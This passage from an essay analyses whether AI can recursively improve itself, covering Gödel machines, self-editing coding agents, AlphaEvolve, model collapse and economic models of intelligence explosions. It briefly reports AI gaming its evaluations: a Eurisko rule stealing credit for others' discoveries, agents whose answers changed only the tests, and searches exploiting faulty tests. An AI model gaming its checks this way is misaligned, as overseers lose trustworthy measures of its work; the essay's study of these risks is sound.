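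Other people hardly checked the original results. The 2009 post *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* says that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed them or seriously tried to. That overlooks Haase's partial reconstruction, but his examples come from mathematics, not fleet design. A few old programs with little independent testing are weak evidence about all possible programs. Showing that self-improvement must always stop would require an argument that covers designs nobody has tried. There are two well-known candidates, one about complexity and one about information.

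#### Making something more complicated than oneself

A car factory has to contain both the plans for the car and the equipment to carry them out, so it can seem obvious that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. If this were true of all machines, each generation of self-designing programs would be simpler than the last.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine shows that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. The machine builds whatever its tape describes and then gives the product a copy of the tape. If someone adds the description of an extra arm to the tape, the machine will build a copy of itself with the extra arm, and that copy can pass the arm on to its own descendants. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann says that above a critical size this process "can become explosive".

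Someone still has to write the description of the arm. In living things, mistakes in copying genes occasionally produce something new, and natural selection removes most of what does not work. Evolution has therefore passed the complexity barrier without a designer, though very slowly.

AM stopped improving because its definitions became harder to change usefully as they grew more complicated. Yampolskiy considers the fundamental open problem to be whether a system can deliberately invent one that is more capable "and so a more complex system". But a better program can also be simpler. Lenat and two other researchers condensed AM's 243 heuristics into fifty for Eurisko, and these did most of what the originals had done. This does not show that a program could have done the condensing.

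#### Learning something that was not already there

The argument about information is harder to dismiss. If a program has no input and no source of random numbers, its code determines everything it will ever print. Mathematicians can measure the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, the program's output can never contain much more information than its code does. It can print a billion digits of pi, but a short formula for pi contains the same information. So it seems that a program left alone with its own code cannot learn anything new.

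Lenat illustrates this limit with a hypothetical discovery program that experiments on a simulator obeying Newton's laws of motion. The program may rediscover those laws, or find Lagrange's reformulation of them, but it will never find Einstein's, because everything in the simulator follows Newton's.

However, people can have all the information they need and still not know the answer. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but nobody could work out all those moves. Likewise, the Traveller rulebooks determined how good every possible fleet was. The game's designers had analysed the rules on a computer and concluded that about twenty huge ships were best, but Eurisko found a better fleet without any facts from outside the game. To do so, it needed to try enough possibilities and have a reasonable way of choosing which to try next.

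Search can therefore produce useful knowledge without adding information in the mathematical sense. If a better AI design follows from facts that a program already has, the argument does not rule out the program finding it, though the search might need an impractical amount of computing.

Searching within a simulator can't supply facts about the world that the simulator lacks. However many simulated battles Eurisko fought, it could learn how real warships behave only where the rules were realistic. Similarly, a program that relied on a Newtonian simulator would need outside data, such as astronomers' records of Mercury, to discover where Newton's theory fails. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory of general relativity explains the difference.

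The argument rules out a program that learns unlimited facts about the world by examining its own code. It does not apply to a program that can make observations, run experiments or ask people questions. Such a program is not improving entirely by itself, but that matters little to someone who only wants to build strong AI. The same issue arises with language models trained on their own output, where much depends on whether anything outside the model checks that output.

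### Waiting for a proof

A program that can search and experiment still has to avoid changes that make it worse. Eurisko made many such changes. In Lisp, the function EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko sometimes replaced one with the other in its own code. A few replacements were improvements, but most that replaced EQUAL with EQ introduced bugs.

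Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed never to take such a risk. It is a theoretical program with one part that works on whatever task it has, and another that searches for mathematical proofs. Its designers give it a formal description of its hardware, its complete code, its goal and what they know about its surroundings. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It carries on with its ordinary task while searching for proofs about possible changes to its code.
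2. For each change, it tries to prove that switching to the new code now would serve the goal better than keeping the old code and continuing to search.
3. If it finds a proof, it makes the change. Otherwise it leaves the code as it is.

The comparison in the second step includes everything the machine might find later, so the machine will reject a small improvement now if accepting it would spoil its chances of making a bigger one. The machine can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, provided it can prove that this is worthwhile, which makes its self-improvement fully recursive.

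Proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. If each step of a proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10^30 possible proofs of thirty steps. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with other brute-force search methods, which are excellent in theory but need far too much computing in practice. More computing would not solve the whole problem, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs cannot be proved from the machine's starting assumptions. These may include statements that certain changes would improve the program.

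Proof works best when the goal is to make a program do exactly the same job in less time. For example, if someone proves that EQ always gives the same answer as EQUAL at a particular place in the code, it is safe to replace EQUAL with EQ there. It is much harder to prove that a new heuristic will help to discover better chips, because that depends on facts about chips that nobody has yet discovered. The machine can prove nothing about those facts unless its designers have given it suitable assumptions, and if the assumptions are wrong, it may prove that a harmful change is a good one.

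A self-improving program also needs the right goal. One of Eurisko's rules raised its own score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. A Gödel machine whose stated goal was to have high-scoring heuristics could correctly prove that such a rule was an improvement, and would then adopt it.

A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement, so it could run for years without changing a line even if improvements existed. Yampolskiy cites Nivel and Thórisson, who conclude that programs that write their own code will have to rely on experiments because proving every change correct is impractical. Experiments will let some bad changes through, but a program can recover from them if it keeps a copy of its last working version.

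## What current self-improving systems gain, and from where

Nivel and Thórisson expected programs that write their own code to depend on experiments, and recent ones do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself but replaced his proofs with programming tests.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model a programming task and tools for reading, writing and running code. This first agent has only two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. A run then repeats the following cycle 80 times:

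1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent carries out the proposal by editing its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

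On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in public software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, which people had designed, scored 51% on the same tasks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

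The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and to try again if their first answer changed only the tests. Improvements like these help a model use abilities it already has. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best evolved one solved 59.5%. The newer model did not improve results until it had better tools, which suggests that much of the original gain came from removing obstacles to using the model's existing abilities.

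SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Neither fault easily explains a rise of 30 points, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. Better tools might have helped the model reproduce memorised solutions, but the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%.

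### Whether better agents make better edits

Zhang and Hu's team assumed that better agents would also be better at improving themselves, since editing an agent is a programming task. Their main evidence was a comparison run in which the first agent did all the editing, and the best score in that run was only 39%.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) examined the public logs and found little sign that the edits got better over time. In the run that reached 50%, an edit raised the score by 1.1 points on average, and a typical one fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Better parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

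Simulations by He suggest how the score could rise anyway. Each simulated edit had a random effect that averaged zero, and the simulations used the machine's own rules for choosing parents. The median best score across simulated runs was 51%, almost exactly what the real run reached. Breeders can improve a crop in the same way, by planting seed from the best plants, even though useful mutations become no more likely. The simulations show that selection could have been enough to raise the score, but they don't rule out other contributions.

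The agents became more reliable editors. The share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the first agent edited all its descendants, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because their code grew less like its own. The agents' ability to improve themselves increased, but this gain is limited because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 43% can produce at most 2.3 times as many working descendants per attempt.

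The diagnoses do not seem to have directed the edits very precisely either. Among 145 edits that followed a particular failure, 12 fixed that failure, and about 16 would be expected to by chance. The edits are meant to be general improvements, so one could be useful without fixing the failure that prompted it. But an edit that removes the cause of a failure should usually fix that failure, and Rong He calculates that the test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points.

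### Higher scores and editable editors

Later systems differ in how they choose which agent to modify or in what evidence they base the edit on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across several tasks and family lines, whereas earlier systems usually relied on one agent's failure at one task.

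The Mendel version has the highest scores of the group. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot. However, the Mendel version used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the Darwin version used a different language model, so the higher scores do not show how much the new editing method contributed.

A fairer comparison keeps the language model the same and uses problems that weren't used to choose the agent. Darzi and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Polyglot, their method raised the score from 57.4% to 65.2%, while the Huxley method reached 64.0% with the same amount of testing. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, their method raised the score from 82.3% to 86.6%. Making 96 edits and keeping the one that tested best would have given 85.1%, so most of the gain on these easier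 problems did not require a long chain of improvements.

In *Hyperagents* (2026), Jenny Zhang, Zhao and colleagues went further by letting the system change how it makes changes. They put the part that does the task and the part that edits the agent into one program that could rewrite both. The language models, the tests and the method of choosing parents stayed the same. On Polyglot, the system improved about as much as the Darwin version. The team also tried it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing the scoring rule that a simulated robot learns from. The table gives the median scores on test problems, where 1 would be perfect for paper review.

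| Task | First agent | Best agent with a fixed editor | Best agent with an editable editor | Comparison designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting paper acceptance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Writing rules for robot training | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The zero scores make the improvement look larger than it was, because the first agent failed at paper review by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of what the later agents learned was to use the right one. Even so, the gap between the fixed and editable editors suggests that the editors were getting better.

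The team then tested the evolved agents on a new problem, grading solutions to difficult mathematics questions. With the original editor, the median score was still zero after 50 rounds of editing. With an editor that had evolved on paper review and robot training, it reached 0.630. Transferring only the editor gave 0.620, while transferring only the part that did the task gave 0.100. The editor had apparently learned methods that worked on other problems, such as recording which changes had helped.

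This is the best evidence among these systems for recursive self-improvement, but the advantage did not last. After 200 rounds in which the editor could keep changing, agents with the transferred start scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evolved editor helped agents reach a good score sooner but had little effect on how high they eventually scored. *Hyperagents* likewise concludes that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

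### Search guided by an automatic test

A system can also help build its successor without rewriting itself. In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, language models propose changes to code and an automatic test scores every version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. People choose the problem and write the test.

One of these problems was to speed up code that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve made this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The loop is real, since Gemini models helped to train later Gemini models. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

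Making the code 23% faster shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the code took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even if it had run instantly, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of training, and ten successive savings of 1% would still shorten it by less than 10%. The time saved makes a model more capable only if the laboratory uses it for more training or experiments.

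Speed is well suited to automated search because a clock can measure it, and a second test can check that the faster code still gives the right numbers. But a search will exploit any fault in its test, as Eurisko exploited the rules of Traveller. Systems that search for improvements to their own code have the same weakness. AIDE², one of the 2026 systems that Darzi and colleagues mention, therefore keeps a change to its own code only after a separate evaluation that it cannot see.

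### Models trained on their own output

Neither of these methods changes the language model itself. The obvious way to change it without more human text is to train a model on text that it or an earlier model wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeating this carelessly makes models worse. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, describe this decline, known as model collapse, as a progressive loss of variety.

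The loss begins with rare words, facts and phrasings. Suppose a word appears in one of every thousand sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them will contain the word, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Each generation risks losing more, and nothing in the process brings back what was lost. Dohmatob and colleagues later found that even a small proportion of machine-written text can stop larger training sets from producing better models.

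The results are very different if something outside the model checks its output first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics and programming problems. The model attempted the problems many times, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. A program compared its mathematical answers with the known answers and ran its code against tests. This stage of training included no worked solutions, yet the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

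A proof can be checked even when nobody knows it beforehand. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Together with a second system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For AlphaGo Zero, the check came from the rules of Go, which determine the winner.

This is still ordinary learning because the procedure that adjusts the weights remains the one people designed. *Hyperagents* makes the same point about AlphaGo Zero. Such learning could become part of recursive self-improvement if a model that learned to program this way then helped design a better training procedure.

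### Why the check has to come from outside

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every eight attempts. If it trains on all eight answers, seven-eighths of its training examples are wrong, but a checker can discard the failures and leave only the correct answer. The model generates that answer but doesn't identify which of the eight it is. The checker supplies the three bits of information needed to pick it out.

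A model can sometimes recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one, so its judgement of its own answers may be useful. But the lack of knowledge that causes a mistake often also keeps the model from detecting it. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried. In a system called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, which stop improving after a few rounds.

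Rong He also gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and asked it to revise its own instructions. The revised instructions fixed that question about half the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had failed. But they also made the model get 31% of its previously correct answers wrong, often because it had dropped a line about length and format from the instructions. Its score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 revisions were better than the original. The model could not work out from the answer to one question how a change would affect all the others. Someone who tested every revision on the whole set could have kept only those four.

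Checking is limited as a way to build strong AI because the model learns nothing from problems it always solves and has no successful attempts to learn from on problems it never solves. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about that many to produce each example. The starting model therefore has to be good enough to succeed sometimes, or people have to arrange easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

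The check also has to be accurate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 are right, and the tests pass every correct program but also one in twenty of the wrong ones. Then 49 of the 69 programs that pass are wrong, and the model learns mostly from incorrect programs. Harder tasks need more accurate tests because the model produces fewer correct answers.

### Why research is harder to check

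A lot of work in AI research, such as making code faster, can be tested quickly and reliably, but it takes much longer to find out whether a long project has worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 agents in two weeks, running two cycles at a time. If each test had been a month-long research project, the same run would have taken more than three years.

Luck also affects whether a project succeeds, so one success or failure is weak evidence of the researcher's ability. Suppose one version of an AI researcher succeeds in half its projects and the next in 60%. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, you would need to compare about 400 projects from each version. It is easy to find 400 programming exercises, but a laboratory cannot easily run 800 month-long projects to decide whether to keep one edit.

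Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth working on, is the hardest thing to test. A question may look unpromising for years before it turns out to be important, and nobody sees what would have come of the questions a researcher passed over. The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* is a quicker substitute, but its score of 0.710 measures agreement with conference decisions, and reviewers often disagree with one another. A system that learned to do well on such a test might get very good at writing papers that reviewers like without choosing better questions.

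Researchers could perhaps improve the tests along with the agents. Zhang and colleagues mention one attempt, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve too. Something still has to decide which evaluators judge well. A laboratory can eventually find out by training a new model and checking whether it is better, but that is one of the most expensive tests in the field. Taste may also matter less when experiments are cheap, because a system that can try more ideas doesn't have to choose them as well.

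### Is there a mechanism for recursive improvement?

Some critics think the obstacle is in neural networks themselves, whatever tests they have. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes three limits of current methods:

- A network that learns a new task tends to destroy what it learned before. It can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, so the problem is not a lack of room. But an agent that stored and repeatedly relearned all its past experience would soon need too much memory and computing.
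- Nobody can properly understand a network's internal structure. Engineers therefore can't take out one part, improve it and put it back.
- No model can learn from data that does not exist in its training set. This hardly matters for routine work that people already do, but Erden regards it as a serious barrier to expanding knowledge.

Together these suggest that present AI has no mechanism for recursive improvement. If so, a network cannot build on its own discoveries, redesign itself part by part or get beyond what people have already written down. Erden does not consider a singularity impossible, and hopes designs based on newer ideas in evolutionary biology could overcome these limits.

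The third limit is the least convincing objection to self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from solutions it wrote itself. A model can add to its own training set if it can search for new answers and something can check them. Erden's point is much stronger where no such check exists, as in much research.

Forgetting makes improvement more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because laboratories can train a successor on old and new material together. The self-editing agents avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged and keeping what they learn in code and written notes. One of the agents in *Hyperagents* recorded that a recent version was accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to an earlier overcorrection, and wrote stricter criteria for the next version. Such notes can preserve a lesson indefinitely, but they don't make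 the model that reads them more intelligent.

The objection about opaque networks fits the evidence best. The agents edit the readable program around the model but never the model's weights, so they have no direct control over the part of their design that does most of the thinking. Training can still improve the weights without anyone understanding them, just as people bred better wheat before they knew about genes.

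A mechanism for self-improvement therefore exists, and the transferred editor in *Hyperagents* is a small example of it working. It does not yet change the language model itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* proposes agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new model, but leaves this to future work because training a model takes so much computing. AlphaEvolve did improve part of a training process, though people chose which part and decided what counted as better.

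## When partial automation becomes runaway growth

AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so AI is already helping to build AI. Feedback like this is common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. Whether growth accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Even AI well below human level can help, and a simple model shows when its help would be enough for growth to accelerate.

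### A model in which AI does four-fifths of the work

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a research project takes people 100 hours, and that AI can do 80 of those hours of work but none of the other 20. If the AI works twice as fast as people, its part takes 40 hours and the whole project takes 60, so research runs 1.67 times as fast as before. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 hours, so research could never run more than five times as fast as before.

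In general, if AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the speed of research is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

compared with people working alone. In the example, f is 0.8. An AI that cannot do a fifth of AI research is not strong AI, however quickly it does the rest.

Now let A be the AI's capability, and suppose that s is proportional to A, so an AI that is twice as capable does its share twice as fast. Capability grows at a percentage rate proportional to S^λ ÷ A^β, where the two exponents represent opposing effects:

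- λ (lambda) measures how well extra research effort pays. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the speed of research makes capability grow 1.52 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4, doubling capability reduces its growth rate by 24% if the speed of research stays the same.

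A third quantity, η (eta), is the percentage by which S rises when A rises by 1%. A 1% rise in capability therefore raises S^λ by about λη per cent and A^β by about β per cent. The growth rate itself goes up if

λη > β

This returns condition means that each gain in AI must speed up research by more than it makes the next gain harder. If λη equals β, growth is exponential. If λη is smaller, capability keeps increasing, but its percentage growth rate falls.

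While f stays the same, η is the fraction of the project's time that the AI's part takes, because making that part 1% faster saves 1% of the time spent on it. When the AI works at human speed, its part takes 80 of the 100 hours. This makes η 0.8 and λη 0.48, which is more than β, so growth accelerates. When the AI works twice as fast, its part takes 40 of the 60 hours. Then η is two-thirds and λη is 0.4, which equals β, so the acceleration ends.

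| AI's speed on its share (s) | Speed of research (S) | λη | Growth rate of capability, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

AI below human level contributes to the self-improvement loop from the beginning, but the growth rate never rises more than 3% above its starting value, which is too little to call an explosion. Such AI could still be very useful, since a laboratory could do 25 years of research in seven years if the AI did its share of the work ten times as fast as people. If strong AI were 25 years of ordinary research away, the laboratory could build it without runaway growth.

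### When people's share of the work shrinks

As AI becomes more capable, it will probably also learn to do more of the tasks. Raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the limit on research speed from 5 to 10, and raising it to 0.99 raises the limit to 100. But with the exponents above, growth keeps accelerating only if each doubling of capability removes more than 37% of the work that people still do. If people do 20% of the work at first, their share has to fall below about 12.6% after one doubling, 7.9% after two and 5% after three.

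People's share of the tasks never reaches zero, so runaway growth does not require AI that can do everything in a laboratory. This contradicts the opening premise of the argument from timing, that an explosion begins only when a strong AI starts designing better machines. But the AI has to keep learning tasks that only people could do before, and these are likely to be difficult because people will have automated the easy ones first.

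If AI does all the research, S is proportional to A and η is 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, it and all later doublings together take about 93 months, by the same arithmetic that projected an infinite world population in 2026. Capability reaches a thousand times its starting value after about 70 months.

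The economist Charles Jones proposed this model's growth law in 1995 for technology in general. He expected diminishing returns, so a fixed number of human researchers could not sustain even exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains how recent work on AI gets a different result from the same law. If AI does the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI that needs half as much computing. Monthly progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and if the exponent is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example the exponent is 1.2.

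Ord doubts that such a date means much. In the equation, improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. But a laboratory has to design, train and test each new system before it can use it, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. An infinite number of generations can fit into a finite period only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Halving each time would be fast enough, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no date by which capability becomes infinite.

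In the 93-month example, the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months and the twentieth takes less than one. A laboratory that needed three months to train a model could keep to that schedule for a while, but only by getting several doublings out of each generation. Even with a minimum training time, growth could be faster than exponential. An AI whose capability started at 2 and was squared every year, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, would eventually outgrow any exponential curve, but its capability would be finite in every year. Ord thinks a strong feedback loop with a minimum generation time normally produces this kind of growth.

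He also points out that A in such models usually stands for efficiency, the amount of AI labour a given set of chips can supply. The explosion is therefore in the amount of labour, not in the intelligence of any one worker. More copies do not help with work that none of them can do, so for AI below human level, f matters at least as much as speed.

### Measuring the returns to research

The best-known attempt to quantify the returns condition is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. They conclude from evidence about past research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which would make progress extremely fast.

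The returns to software research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the returns are above 1, fully automated research would accelerate, because each doubling of effort would supply more than enough extra AI labour for the next. In the invented example, the returns are λ ÷ β, or 1.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Other researchers' central estimates are 1.89 for language models, about 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for chess programs. Most of these are above 1, but the ranges for vision and chess include values both above and below 1, so those two fields could see either acceleration or a slowdown.

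Returns above 1 are also little guide to how far the growth would go. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, which builds on Eth and Davidson's work, therefore includes the distance between present software and the best software possible, the initial speed-up from automation, and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel. If existing software were already within a factor of ten of the best possible, even very high returns could not produce more than a tenfold gain.

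These calculations mostly begin with AI that can do all the research, so they cannot show whether weaker AI could get there. Tadepalli's model is more useful for this because people always keep some of the tasks. It uses Jones's growth law and has two conditions, both of which an explosion must meet:

- AI must become efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do. This is λη > β again, with η now standing for the percentage rise in AI labour per unit of computing.
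- The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. Otherwise people hold up the research, as in the model with f fixed at 0.8.

Improving AI's efficiency and automating new tasks cannot replace each other. Making AI more efficient at the same tasks soon achieves little, because the tasks left to humans take up nearly all the time. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same number of chips is spread over more tasks, so each gets less computing.

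Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. These figures imply returns of 1.07, just enough for acceleration.

To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. As this length increases, AI can do more of the work in a laboratory. If long tasks are as common in research as they are in METR's collection, each doubling of the length lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the recent increase in length to better software and the rest to more computing. On these figures the second condition holds easily,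 with returns of 3.45 against a required 1. The returns are this high partly because of an assumption that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Under the stricter assumption in the small model above, that it cannot, the same figures would still give about 1.35.

When Tadepalli varied all the estimates within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. The ranges are partly guesswork, and estimates of past efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

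That result may overestimate how far the human share of the work would fall. It assumes that an AI that can do tasks of a certain length can also do all shorter ones. But a researcher might spend five minutes deciding which experiment to run and a week programming it, and the decision might be the part that AI can't do. If a few such decisions were very hard to automate, people's share of the work would shrink quickly at first and then hardly at all. Research would then speed up for a time without running away.

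### Waiting for chips

Tadepalli's model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing needed for their experiments, which may be a much bigger obstacle. According to one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model.

Waiting for chips has the same effect as waiting for people. Suppose AI can do all the thinking in a 100-hour project, but 20 of those hours go on running experiments and the laboratory can't get more chips. Research again can't run more than five times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. A laboratory could therefore have strong AI, able to match people at everything, and still not see progress accelerate.

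Runaway growth depends heavily on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, a project needs the two in a fixed ratio, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame, so extra thinking is useless without extra computing to run experiments. If σ is well above 1, a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other.

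Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for research at leading AI laboratories and got opposite results from two models. In their basic model, research labour and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion. In their other model, researchers have to test ideas on systems as large as the best current ones, which takes more computing as those systems grow. σ is then close to zero, so extra AI researchers achieve little without extra chips.

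The data cannot show which model is right. Laboratories publish little about their spending, so Whitfill and Wu had to construct much of their data on wages and research computing. They would like to run controlled trials that give some teams more researchers or more computing than others. Such trials would be expensive but would address the question much more directly than comparing past budgets.

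Eth and Davidson accept that experiments need a lot of computing and that training a new system from scratch takes months, but they think there are ways round both obstacles. Better algorithms have reduced the computing that experiments and training runs need, so AI researchers might be able to run more of them on the same chips. This should work well for ideas that researchers can test on small models. It works less well if ideas that succeed in small models often fail in large ones, because each reliable test then still takes a large part of the laboratory's chips.

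Faster training would also shorten the delay, but Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum eventually. Laboratories could avoid some of the wait by improving the program around the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or by training an existing model further. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that gains made without a new model soon become smaller.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

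Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They mean acceleration that would continue even if laboratories hired nobody else and bought no more chips. To estimate this, they follow one improvement all the way round the loop:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. A doubling of effort therefore seems to produce about one doubling of efficiency.
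2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.
3. Those 4.5 points make AI more useful to researchers. To complete the loop, they have to produce at least another doubling of research effort.

They calculate that this requires each point on the index to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

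The real gain per point appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain was about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate for people's own tasks, it would exaggerate the effect on research as a whole, which also needs computing.

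A different estimate in the first step could reverse the answer. Some researchers think algorithmic efficiency has recently grown tenfold a year, not threefold. If so, and if the other figures stayed the same, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the reported 9% would be more than enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has also grown much faster, each point would need to add more than 7%.

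In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop was not yet strong enough in 2026, but very weak evidence about 2028.

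#### Short-lived or narrow acceleration

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay so. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that process's computing to almost nothing, training would still need half as much computing as before. Progress would speed up while the improvements lasted and then stop. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others.

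AI might also improve very quickly, but only at the abilities that AI research needs. Algorithms are easy to test, so a system might become excellent at optimising them while making slow progress in law, management or other work where good answers are hard to check. AI research could then accelerate without producing strong AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than acceleration in everything.

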